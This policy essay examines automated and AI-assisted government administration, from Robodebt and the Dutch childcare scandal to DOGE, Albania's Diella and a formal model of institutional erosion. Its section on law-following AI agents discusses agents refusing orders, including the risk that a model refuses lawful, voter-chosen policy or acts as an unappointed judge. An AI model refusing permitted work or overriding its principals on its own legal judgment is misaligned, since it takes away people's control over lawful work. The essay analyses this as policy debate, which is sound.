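Robodebt was the nickname of a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2020 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains how it worked. Many recipients' benefits depended on their income, which they had to report every fortnight. The tax office had income figures from employers that covered longer periods. The scheme's software spread each figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported.

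Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported that she was earning nothing. Averaged over the year, her income was A$500 a fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she claimed. If she didn't respond, or the department wasn't satisfied with her explanation, it demanded the money back and added a 10% "recovery fee". It could deduct the debt from her benefits, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

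Before Robodebt, computers also looked for discrepancies, but an officer reviewed the most suspicious ones and often contacted the employer. The computers found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff had time to investigate about 20,000. Robodebt could send an estimated 20,000 notices a week.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

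People could appeal, and many won. Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 cases and accepted averaging in about 114. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, held that the method was unlawful. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to address specific legal questions, but it did not attend, and its written submissions did not address two of the questions. The Canberra Times reports that he ruled the same way four more times that year.

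None of this stopped the scheme, because first-tier decisions applied only to the person who had appealed and the tribunal did not publish them. If the department had appealed, the second tier would probably have published its decision. Instead the department accepted each loss and kept using averaging on everyone else. Kyrou quotes internal advice from May 2018 against challenging one ruling, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, later admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)).

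Other checks were also weak. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients. A Senate committee wanted the scheme suspended, but the government did not have to comply. The Administrative Review Council, which monitored this area of law, had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget. Averaging ended after Victoria Legal Aid helped a recipient sue in the Federal Court. In November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that the method was unlawful.

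A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes its main finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The report's preface, reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, also criticises how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" and describes dishonesty and collusion.

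Punishment has been slower. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reinvestigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, hearing 39 witnesses in private. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, a March 2026 opinion piece in Independent Australia, criticises the secrecy for keeping the evidence from the public. It also says that reports of the findings "all but exonerated" the minister and the senior official at the centre of the affair.

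The legal reforms look more useful. The tribunal's replacement must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. The government also revived the review council. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal and so is hardly neutral, thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have taken steps to address Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a guiding decision by offering to settle. Still, the reforms correct the main weakness, which was that other people learned nothing from one person's successful appeal.

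### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. It ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. A parent who could not show that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit, even if only a few hundred euros were in doubt.

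Software had a smaller role than in Robodebt. From 2013, a model trained on past cases scored applications for the risk of error, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged an application. When a parent asked what she had done wrong, the official might therefore not have known.

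The all-or-nothing repayments came from officials' reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. In 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the tax authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the judges as well as the tax authority.

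The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election in March, and he stayed in office. Voters could have removed those responsible, but they chose not to or cared more about other issues. Either way, the election did little to correct the failure of officials and courts.

### What the software caused

Robodebt would have been unlawful even if officers had applied its averaging rule by hand. In December 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, but the government went ahead without changing the law. Software let the government apply the rule to many more people. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, officers would have reached about 80,000 people in four years, around a fifth of the number affected. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because officers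 could have worked faster without proper checks. But they would also have had to speak to the people they were accusing, and some would have noticed that the debts made no sense.

Some officials did notice problems, even with the software in place. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes public servants who felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some who left the service. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, had expressed reservations in 2014. In the Netherlands, Palmen's advice was also disregarded.

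These cases support only part of what Kulveit and colleagues say about officials. Staff time limited how many people a bad rule could hurt, and automation removed that limit. But officials' ability to object helped very little when managers could ignore them. A department that punishes caseworkers who complain still pays for human staff but loses much of the protection they could provide. It would be better if officials could take legal objections to a body outside the department, and the department had to answer them.

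Both scandals also harmed people who depended on the state for money and had little bargaining power. That fits the theory that governments treat people worse when they need them less, but mistakes in a welfare system would mostly harm people on welfare even if the theory were wrong.

### Language models in the American cuts of 2025

The newest cases involve language models, and most of the evidence comes from journalists rather than inquiries. In January 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team led in practice by Elon Musk, to cut federal spending and staff. That June, ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had built a tool to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool used a language model to judge whether the work in each contract was necessary, based on roughly the first 10,000 characters. It flagged more than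 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars.

The department said that its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any, and the engineer said that nobody should simply do what his code recommended. The quality of these reviews matters more than the tool's error rate. A specialist who knows why a hospital needs a contract can correct a bad label in minutes, but only if she still has her job and enough time to check.

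DOGE planned to use a second AI tool to help eliminate half of roughly 200,000 federal rules within a year of Trump's inauguration, according to a *Washington Post* report from July 2025. Agencies normally have to give reasons for repealing a rule, and courts can reject bad reasons. If a model can draft thousands of plausible justifications, opponents have to find the weak ones and sue over each with the same number of lawyers as before.

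Political appointees, not AI, decided on the cuts, and they could remove officials who got in the way without help from software. David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the Treasury, left in January 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access to the government's payment system. DOGE got access soon afterward. AI made it easier for a small team that knew little about an agency to start cutting it, which is a real change, but a much smaller one than replacing the civil service.

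Schneier and Sanders describe a programme in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, that pays companies to use AI to reject requests for treatment considered wasteful. Critics say this puts a bounty on denying care. Schneier and Sanders point out that the government could have used AI to approve necessary treatment faster instead. The payment rule matters more here than the AI model, because a company that earned money by refusing care would have a reason to refuse too much even if it used doctors instead of AI.

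### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. It had begun that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal, which a state agency built with help from Microsoft. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them entirely free of corruption. The presidential decree, however, made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

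The aim is reasonable, because contract fraud has been a serious problem in Albania and a program has no family or friends to favour. But someone has to write the criteria, choose the documents Diella receives and decide when to overrule it. A corrupt official with control over any of these could still steer a contract to a friend, and the award would look more impartial than before. When Rama made the announcement, his government gave no details of human oversight.

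Unlike Diella, an AI system with the title of minister, a human minister can resign, answer questions in parliament or go to prison. Parliament can still question Prime Minister Rama about Diella, so some accountability remains, but he is likely to know less about procurement than a human minister would because he has to answer for everything else too. Losing bidders would be better protected by published criteria, a written reason for each award and an appeal to someone outside the prime minister's control, and with these safeguards Diella's title would matter little.

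### Six systems under different governments

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems used for policing, welfare, transport and war. They found that democracies and autocracies shared several features that help authoritarian practices, such as linked databases, legal gaps and human checks that nobody enforces. They had expected these features to differ between the two.

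Moscow introduced its Sfera facial recognition system as a way for metro passengers to pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, and people who had protested before reported being arrested ahead of public holidays. Mahoney and Thelen would call this conversion, because the government turned existing cameras from a public service into a tool of repression. Police still had to make the arrests, but they needed far fewer officers to find the protesters.

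In Xinjiang, the Chinese police platform IJOP gathers medical, location and communications data about the Uyghur minority. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules determined who was detained, so the data and the willingness to use them mattered more than sophisticated prediction.

Human review failed in some of the democratic cases too. Flock Safety, a private company, provides number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Police officers must log a reason for each search, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Sania and colleagues also cite investigative reports that Israeli analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a military system called Lavender, checking only that the person was male. The Israeli military says analysts verify targets against international law and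 its own rules.

Amsterdam did better when it tested SlimmeCheck, a model for detecting welfare fraud. The city found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens. Officials abandoned it after several bias audits and evidence that it performed worse than the existing process. This happened in the same country as the childcare benefits scandal. Amsterdam's officials clearly still had the ability to notice and correct such problems, contrary to the accumulation argument that public bodies lose it.

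Sania and colleagues examined six hand-picked systems, so their study can't show how common any of this is. They looked for features that help authoritarianism and left those that restrain it for later research, which made them more likely to find danger than safety. With only one system per country, they also can't separate the government's effect from the technology's. The study is still useful as a list of things to check before buying a system, and much the same list applies when the buyer is a democracy.

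### Buying a model and its developer's values

Most governments can't train a leading AI model, so they buy access to one. Its developer has already decided which requests the model should refuse, which topics need caution and which views count as reasonable. Developers write many of these decisions into a document, sometimes called a constitution or model specification, and train the model to follow it. If a health ministry uses such a model to answer questions about assisted dying, the answers may reflect a foreign company's judgement on a question that the ministry's own parliament has debated for years.

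A supplier can also cut a government off, as the United States has done to some countries by restricting exports of advanced chips. That pressure is obvious, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry more about built-in values, because the government may not notice that it has accepted them.

Worries about the values of AI models used in government are easy to overstate, because human civil servants and the consultants who advise them have values too. A government can also give a model its own instructions or train it further, and the French government built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. Countries can run open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and one capable country could adapt a model for its neighbours. But these countries would still need chips from a few suppliers, and the neighbours would have to agree on whose values to use. Busy purchasing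 departments also tend to choose products that come with support and a contract.

The risk is therefore greatest for governments without the staff to change or even test the defaults. As a cheap first step, a government could ask a model several hundred questions on which the country's law or parliament has taken a position, and publish the answers before signing the contract. Some choices would still be hard to detect, because a model can stay within the law while consistently presenting one side's arguments first.

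Elected officials may sometimes welcome the limits a developer sets on its AI model. If the model refuses to help an agency spy on journalists, the company has restrained the government when nobody else did. But the same company could refuse to help carry out a lawful policy that voters had chosen, and voters could not remove the company at an election.

### What auditors and legislators can still see

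Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see two obstacles to auditing AI decisions besides the large number of decisions. Nobody can cross-examine a model, as a court would cross-examine a witness, to find out whether its explanation matches how it reached its answer. Trade secrets and contracts may also prevent auditors from examining the model at all.

Even when an agency makes a very large number of decisions, an auditor can estimate the overall error rate quite well from a random sample. If 5% of 1,000 sampled decisions are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and that range is almost the same whether the agency made one million decisions or ten million. Sampling is much worse at finding a serious mistake that affects a small group. If a mistake affects 200 people out of a million, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of including none of them. Those 200 people need an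 appeal that works, because they may be the only ones who know that something is wrong.

People can't audit a system unless they know it exists. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports on a review by Australia's information regulator in October 2025, more than two years after the Robodebt inquiry. The review covered 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and ten didn't mention the subject. One agency said publicly that it did not use AI without human oversight, although other evidence showed that it calculated fees automatically. A fee calculator may not count as AI, so the statement could be true and still mislead people. Some of the other agencies may not have automated any decisions, but a citizen could not tell which.

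Legislators have a related problem, because they usually learn what an agency does by questioning the people who run it, and those people can only explain a system they understand. AI could also help a small committee read an agency's files. Schneier and Sanders report that about a fifth of staff in American state legislatures already used AI by the end of 2024. But if the agency buys its own tools and also supplies the summaries that legislators read, AI will only help the committee learn more quickly what the agency wants it to know.

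### Can automation hold officials to the law?

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are more optimistic. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they argue that American agencies can use machine learning without violating the principles of administrative law. Officials have to state an algorithm's goal precisely, whereas a human official may have only a vague instruction and a great deal of freedom. In later work on transparency, they argue that an agency can justify an algorithm by disclosing its purpose, design and test results, even if nobody can intuitively explain every prediction.

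Robodebt is a good test of this because its central rule, income averaging, was about as precise as a rule can be. The rule was still unlawful, and its precision allowed the same mistake to affect hundreds of thousands of people. But that precision also helped to undo the damage, because once the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts that depended on it. In 2020 it promised to repay 470,000 of them in full. In the Netherlands, where officials had made many separate judgements, working out what each family was owed has taken years.

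So automation can make a mistake much bigger but also easier to find and reverse. Whether the easier correction makes up for the bigger mistake depends on how soon someone outside the agency sees the rule. Publishing the averaging formula in 2015, with a few worked examples like the student's, would probably have exposed the flaw within weeks. A system that learns its rules from data, or a language model that writes a new justification for each case, gives outsiders less to read. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is therefore strongest for simple published rules and weaker for the systems governments are starting to buy.

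### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

If software replaces officials who might refuse illegal orders, perhaps it could be designed to refuse them too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to obey a broad set of laws even when their users order otherwise. They call agents that would instead do whatever their masters want "AI henchmen" and consider them especially dangerous in government, where the reluctance of human officials has been an important protection.

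The proposal has advantages over relying on human courage. An agent has no career or family to protect, so a minister can't frighten it by dismissing a colleague. If every agent in a department refused to falsify records, the minister would need to find people to do it, and they might refuse too. But copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, so 100 of them may all miss a problem that one official in 100 would have seen.

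Flagrant cases, such as an order to forge evidence, are fairly easy to judge, but Robodebt was harder. An agent running the scheme could have read the statute and the 2014 legal advice and refused to use averaging. However, the department might have withheld that advice and the unpublished tribunal rulings. Even with all the rulings, the agent would have found that about 79% questioned averaging and 21% accepted it. Refusing would have been right, but an agent that stopped every programme whose legality some tribunal members doubted would also stop many lawful ones.

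Someone therefore has to decide what the law means for the agent, and each option has a drawback. If the agency's own lawyers decide, the agent will refuse only what the executive already admits is illegal. In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal employees not to advance, in their official work, any interpretation of the law that contradicts his or the attorney general's. An agent that followed the same order would offer very little protection against either of them. If the developer decides, a private company sets legal limits on an elected government. If the model itself decides, it has something like a judge's power, but nobody has appointed it and nobody can hear an appeal against its decisions.

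Courts are the best answer, but they are slow and usually need someone to bring a case. A workable version might have the agent refuse only clear violations, treat court rulings as binding, and send doubtful orders to a reviewer outside the agency, with a short deadline so that lawful programmes could continue. The agency would have to give the reviewer its legal advice and any rulings against it. In Australia, an independent lawyer could then have reviewed averaging in 2015, when the scheme was still a pilot.

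Even an AI agent that follows the law would do little to restrain a government that changes the law first. In Hungary's justice ministry, such an agent would have processed judges' forced retirements until the Constitutional Court annulled the law requiring them.

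## A formal model of when automated administration becomes open to abuse

A new government that inherits an automated system for sorting lawful decisions from unlawful ones may be able to abuse it without changing the law. Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, a preprint from April 2026, models this in two stages. In the first, a government acting in good faith uses AI to check official decisions against the law. The AI gives only a probability that a decision is lawful, so the agency adds fixed cut-offs, standard reasons and records. Each proposed action then passes or is delayed, revised or blocked. In the second stage, an autocrat takes office and inherits the system.

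In the model, the autocrat can escape the limits on his power in two ways. The first is overt abuse, which is clearly unlawful and succeeds only if nobody stops it. The second is formally lawful erosion, which relies on actions whose legality is open to dispute. These actions pass review but weaken the bodies that could reverse them. This second way resembles autocratic legalism, except that it works through an agency's procedures rather than parliament.

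### How the model counts risk

The model has five main quantities:

- Scale (x) is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, from 0 to 1.
- Codification (s) is how far the agency has turned broad legal standards into fixed, repeatable tests, also from 0 to 1.
- Safeguards (r) are protections such as independent reviewers and quick appeals.
- Baseline vulnerability (μ0) is the risk that would exist without any automated review.
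- Sensitivity (η) is how strongly scale and codification together add to that risk. Better safeguards lower both μ0 and η.

The chance that formally lawful erosion succeeds under an autocrat is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ0 + η·x·s))

The sum μ0 + η·x·s is the average number of damaging actions that pass review and last long enough to matter while the autocrat consolidates power. If these actions happen independently of one another, the chance of none is exp(−(μ0 + η·x·s)), and p, the chance of at least one, is 1 minus that. p applies only once an autocrat is in office. If the chance of an autocrat taking office is 10% and p is 20%, the chance that an autocrat takes office and at least one such action follows is 2%.

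The model multiplies scale by codification, so a rigid procedure in one small office adds little risk. But Peterson expects the two to rise together, because staff can check only so many cases by hand. Suppose they have time to check 10% of all government decisions. If 20% of decisions go through the system, staff can check half of those. If 80% do, they can check only one in eight, and fixed rules have to settle the rest.

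### The critical scale

Once someone has chosen a tolerable chance of erosion, written p̄, the formula gives the largest scale that stays within it:

x_crit = (−ln(1 − p̄) − μ0) / (η·s)

Suppose μ0 is 0.05, η is 0.5, s is 0.8 and the tolerable chance is 20%. The critical scale is then (0.223 − 0.05) / 0.4, or about 0.43, so the government can put up to about 43% of its decisions through the system. If better safeguards halve η, the critical scale doubles to about 0.87.

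| Share of decisions in the system | Chance of erosion with η = 0.5 | Chance of erosion with η = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 12% | 9% |
| 0.43 | 20% | 13% |
| 0.87 | 33% | 20% |
| 1.00 | 36% | 22% |

If the formula gives a negative number, the critical scale is zero. For example, when μ0 is 0.25, the chance of erosion is 22% before the government automates anything, so no limit on AI could bring it down to 20%. The model is therefore consistent with the objection that autocrats, rather than software, are usually the main problem. A country with weak courts would have to strengthen them before limits on AI could bring the risk down to that level.

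Peterson writes that the danger rises sharply as the system grows, but the basic formula doesn't show this. With codification held fixed, each decision added to the system increases the risk slightly less than the one before, and going from 42% to 44% of decisions adds less than one percentage point. The risk rises at an increasing rate only if growth also forces the agency to codify more. If the level of codification always equalled the share of decisions in the system (s = x), the first fifth of decisions would add about 2 percentage points of risk and the last fifth about 11.

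The number of successes an autocrat needs matters much more. The basic formula assumes one is enough, although Peterson allows that success to be a short sequence of actions. An appendix considers cases that need several. If the autocrat needs two, the chance of erosion at a scale of 0.43 falls from 20% to about 2%, and it stays below 8% even with complete automation. Hungary's government needed many separate laws to weaken its courts, so assuming that one success is enough may be too pessimistic.

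### When more codification adds risk

Peterson's second result is that codification protects a democracy at first but can later endanger it. Clear rules and records make blatant abuse easier to detect, but most of this benefit comes early. Stable tests also make it easier for people inside government to learn which actions will pass.

If F0 is the chance that overt abuse succeeds, the chance that at least one of the two routes succeeds is

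F = 1 − (1 − F0)·(1 − p)

Suppose F0 = 0.4·exp(−3s), so overt abuse has a 40% chance of success without codification and a much smaller chance with it. Let η·x = 0.2 and μ0 = 0.05 again.

| Codification (s) | Overt abuse succeeds | Lawful erosion succeeds | At least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.30 | 16% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.62 | 6% | 16% | 21% |
| 1 | 2% | 22% | 24% |

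More codification adds risk once (1 − F0)·η·x exceeds the rate at which F0 is falling. Here that happens at s ≈ 0.62, when exp(−3s) drops to 0.156.

In this example, too little codification is far more dangerous than too much. Raising codification from 0 to 0.62 halves the total risk, and raising it further to 1 adds back less than three points. Too much codification adds more risk in larger systems. If the scale doubles, so that η·x is 0.4, risk is lowest at about 0.41, and full codification adds nearly nine points to that minimum.

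Peterson also splits codification into auditability, which lets outsiders see what an agency did and why, and standardisation, which applies the same tests everywhere. In the model, auditability always lowers the risk of abuse and standardisation always raises it. An agency could therefore keep detailed records of each refusal without making every office use the same cut-off. But identical cut-offs also protect applicants from arbitrary officials. The model counts that benefit separately, as part of good government, so a less standardised system is not necessarily better just because its risk score is lower.

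Standardisation may not always raise the risk either, because clearer rules leave the law open to dispute in fewer cases. If doubling s more than halved the share of such cases, the risk of lawful erosion would fall. Peterson accepts this but thinks fixed procedures often leave the underlying constitutional disagreement unsettled. That is plausible for disputes about executive power, but less so for routine questions such as how to calculate a benefit.

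### Automation adopted under temporary pressure

The third result is that a crisis can lead a government to automate past the critical scale if its safeguards stay the same, even if it weighs the benefits and risks honestly. In the model, the government compares the value of faster administration with its cost and the expected loss if an autocrat inherits the system. A backlog or budget crisis makes speed more valuable, so the government adopts more AI.

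Suppose a backlog leads the government from the first example to raise the scale from 0.4 to 0.6. The chance of erosion rises from 19% to 25%. By the time the backlog clears, the agency has reorganised its work around the system, so Peterson treats the new scale as fixed for the time being and lets the government reduce only standardisation, s. The government would have to lower s from 0.8 to about 0.58 to bring the chance down to 20%. If it stops at 0.7, the chance is still 23%.

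The government may stop making repairs before the risk falls to the 20% limit if each repair costs more than the last but removes about the same amount of risk. Peterson proves that this happens when the first repairs are worth their cost and the last ones needed to reach the limit are not. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the proof shows that incomplete repair is possible, not that it is common. Stopping early is not necessarily a mistake, since the government has weighed the risk and accepted more of it than whoever chose the limit.

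The assumption that larger systems are harder to undo seems reasonable. Amsterdam could drop its welfare fraud model fairly easily because the city was still testing it. An agency that had dismissed its investigators and built every later step around the model's scores would have had much more to rebuild.

### Three safeguards

Peterson describes three kinds of safeguard:

- Limits on access stop political leaders from putting unlimited proposals through the review process on their own authority. Dividing duties among several officials is one way to do this.
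- Separation of review from operation gives the job of judging proposals to people who do not carry them out and do not answer to those who do.
- Fast challenge and remedy lets courts or other bodies reverse a harmful action before it has lasting effects.

All three safeguards reduce sensitivity, and the first and third also reduce baseline vulnerability. In one version of the model, η is the product of three factors, one for each safeguard. Halving all three factors cuts η to an eighth of its value, from 0.5 to about 0.06 in the first example. The chance of erosion then stays below 20% even if every decision goes through the system. No safeguard can reduce its factor to zero, because a fair hearing takes time and a government has to be able to make proposals.

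Safeguards also tend to arrive late. An agency can buy software within a budget year, but an independent reviewer needs a statute, staff and secure funding. Some safeguards are not enforced, like the human checks that Sania and colleagues examined. Their case studies can show that a safeguard failed, but not how much a working one would have lowered η.

The model's most serious omission is any attempt by the autocrat to weaken the safeguards they inherit. A real autocrat would probably try to dismiss the reviewers, but Peterson leaves the weakening of safeguards over time to later work. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court made such dismissals easier by ending a ninety-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect expert agencies from presidential removals (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). An independent reviewer inside the executive branch would now be harder to protect.

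### A detention tool that changed hands

The automated Risk Classification Assessment used in American immigration enforcement shows what an inherited system can look like. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used it since 2012 to recommend whether to detain or release migrants. For *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained its scoring rules through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. Officials had promised that the tool would make detention more uniform, transparent and rational. But ICE told supervisors that they could override it to follow local policy, and then changed the scoring to reduce overrides, raising some characteristics from low risk to moderate.

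ICE made several of these changes before Donald Trump took office in 2017. His administration then removed the tool's ability to recommend release. The Department of Homeland Security said this brought the process into line with a new executive order, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

A class action challenged ICE detention in the New York area. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE had released about 47% of low-risk detainees from 2013 to June 2017 and 3% over roughly the next two years. The government denied having a policy of refusing release. On 31 March 2020, a judge ordered the New York office to resume assessing each person individually, and later explained that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. The tool may not have caused the fall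 in releases, because ICE officers made the final decisions and may have been following the alleged policy.

Peterson's model fits this case only partly. As in the model, a later government inherited a tool meant to make decisions more consistent, but it changed the tool instead of working within its existing tests. The earlier government had also changed the tool, so the case doesn't divide neatly into a well-meaning builder and an abusive successor. The second safeguard should therefore also stop the officials who run a system from rewriting it on their own. Caputo proposes a suitable rule, under which an agency must go through a new legal process when an update to an AI system effectively changes the rule the system applies. Removing the option to recommend release would almost certainly require that process.

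The case also shows that a fast remedy depends on how soon someone can bring a challenge. The order came almost three years after the change, but only about a month after the lawsuit began. The plaintiffs' lawyers had to use freedom of information requests to get the release figures. Caputo argues that AI could help by letting courts, legislators and the public search large official records cheaply. In Peterson's terms, that would improve auditability and speed up challenges, but only if the agency released the records.

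### What data would test the model

Peterson has not estimated any of the parameters, and all the values in the worked examples are invented. The main results still hold under some changes to the formula, since they require only that risk rises with scale and codification, but that assumption is the claim that most needs evidence.

The formula's assumption that failures are independent also matters. Peterson suggests that shared software makes scale more dangerous than the formula implies, because a weakness in one agency's system may exist in others. He is right that a shared weakness can do more damage, but it doesn't necessarily make a failure more likely. If ten agencies each have a 2% chance of a serious failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 18%. If all ten share the same weakness and fail together, the chance is only 2%, but the failure affects all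 ten.

To test the model, researchers would first have to measure scale. Caputo reports that the US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". But the inventory counts uses, not decisions, so a tool that screens a million benefit claims has the same weight as one that sorts a small office's mail. To measure scale, researchers would need agencies to publish the share of their decisions that go through each system. They could measure codification by giving the same test cases to different offices and seeing how often the results match. They could measure one of the safeguards by the time between a harmful decision and its reversal.

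Peterson predicts that after a change of government, disputed actions will pass review more often in agencies with more automation and more stable tests. The effect should be weaker where AI only advises officials or where review is separate from operation. Researchers could test this by comparing early and late adopters before and after the same election. They would need to look at actions that weaken courts, elections or appeals, because every new government changes policy and most of those changes are harmless. Autocratic takeovers are rare, so even a good study would probably have few cases.

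The prediction about incomplete repair is easier to check. Researchers could list the systems that governments adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic and count how many the governments had fully removed, partly removed or expanded five years later. If governments usually removed even the large systems once they no longer needed them, that would count against the third result.

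## Why the living may owe later generations working institutions

People inherit their courts, legislatures and electoral rules from predecessors they could not vote out. If those predecessors let an institution decay, their successors have to live with the result, which could be an injustice or merely bad luck. *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* (Tasaki and Kameyama, 2024) quotes a 1997 declaration that recognises responsibilities to future generations, and the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss has proposed three duties between generations. But why would the living owe anything to people who do not exist yet, and why institutions in particular?

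### Democratic trusteeship

Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, argues that present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process for the citizens who come after them. He calls this democratic trusteeship. His argument has four steps, though he does not number them:

1. Later citizens will live under laws and institutions that earlier citizens made.
2. They have no vote on those laws now, and giving the vote to more living people would not change that.
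3. People who have to obey laws should have a voice in making them, and should be able to hold the officials who apply them to account.
4. The living should therefore leave later citizens at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have themselves.

The first step matters only if inherited institutions are hard to change, because later citizens would have little to complain about if they could easily undo whatever they disliked. Thompson argues that undoing the damage is often difficult or futile. Democracies depend on customs and informal norms that take a long time to develop, and citizens who lose confidence in their form of government may never regain it.

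One objection to the second step is that parents speak for their children. Thompson accepts that parents care about their children, but points out that these ties weaken over time, while some policies have their largest effects a century later. Elected officials also want results before their terms end. These problems don't mean that autocracies protect future generations better. In *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy says that democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children.

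The argument's moral force comes mostly from its third step, which extends the democratic principle that gives living people a vote to people who will live later. This step also covers contestability, because citizens can hardly hold officials to account without it. Emmelhainz goes further in *Intergenerational Legitimacy*, arguing that decisions which ignore their effects on future generations are partly illegitimate today. Thompson's argument doesn't depend on this stronger claim.

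The fourth step does not follow from the third alone, because later citizens may be entitled to some voice without being entitled to as much as people have now. Thompson connects the two steps by adapting John Locke's rule that people may take land for themselves if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Whatever entitles present citizens to govern themselves will also entitle their successors, so the present generation has no good reason to keep a larger voice for itself.

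Thompson argues that uncertainty about what later generations will want is a reason for the living to make sure those generations can decide for themselves. He doesn't want to freeze today's constitution, because later citizens may prefer proportional representation, more referendums or a parliamentary system instead of a presidential one. He thinks they need competent control, meaning that a majority can reach a settled and informed judgement and has institutions robust enough to support it.

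Thompson also offers a more demanding version, in which each generation should give its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own. The two versions differ most after a decline. Suppose a war destroys half of a country's courts. Under the weaker version, the next generation only has to pass on the damaged system it inherited, so nobody would ever have to rebuild it. Smith (2023), in *Deepening Democracy for the Long Term*, thinks democratic culture has deteriorated in recent years and wants to hand on something better, with much more public participation. The weaker version is easier to defend, but it requires too little of countries that start with bad institutions.

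### People who would not otherwise exist

The non-identity problem, described by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, complicates the idea that the living can harm people in the distant future. Suppose a country abolishes its independent courts, and 150 years later a woman has no way to challenge the seizure of her house. Abolishing the courts changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. If the country had kept the courts, her great-grandparents would probably never have met, and she would not exist. As long as her life is worth living, the abolition hasn't made her worse off, so it is hard to say that it harmed her.

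Karnein (2015), in *Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations*, answers with the example of a bomb planted under a kindergarten and set to explode in six years, killing children not yet born. In one version, the bomber is a fertility doctor. Because she is away planting the bomb, her assistant implants the wrong embryos, which grow into four of the children who later die. Those four would never have existed without the plot, yet the doctor clearly wrongs them. Karnein concludes that their right not to be killed by a bomb comes simply from being persons, whoever they turn out to be.

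The explosion leaves the children worse off than if someone had defused the bomb after their birth. The woman's case differs slightly because she has lived without courts all her life, but she too would be better off if someone restored them tomorrow. If the people who abolished the courts also made it impossible to restore them, they did something close to building a bomb that nobody can defuse.

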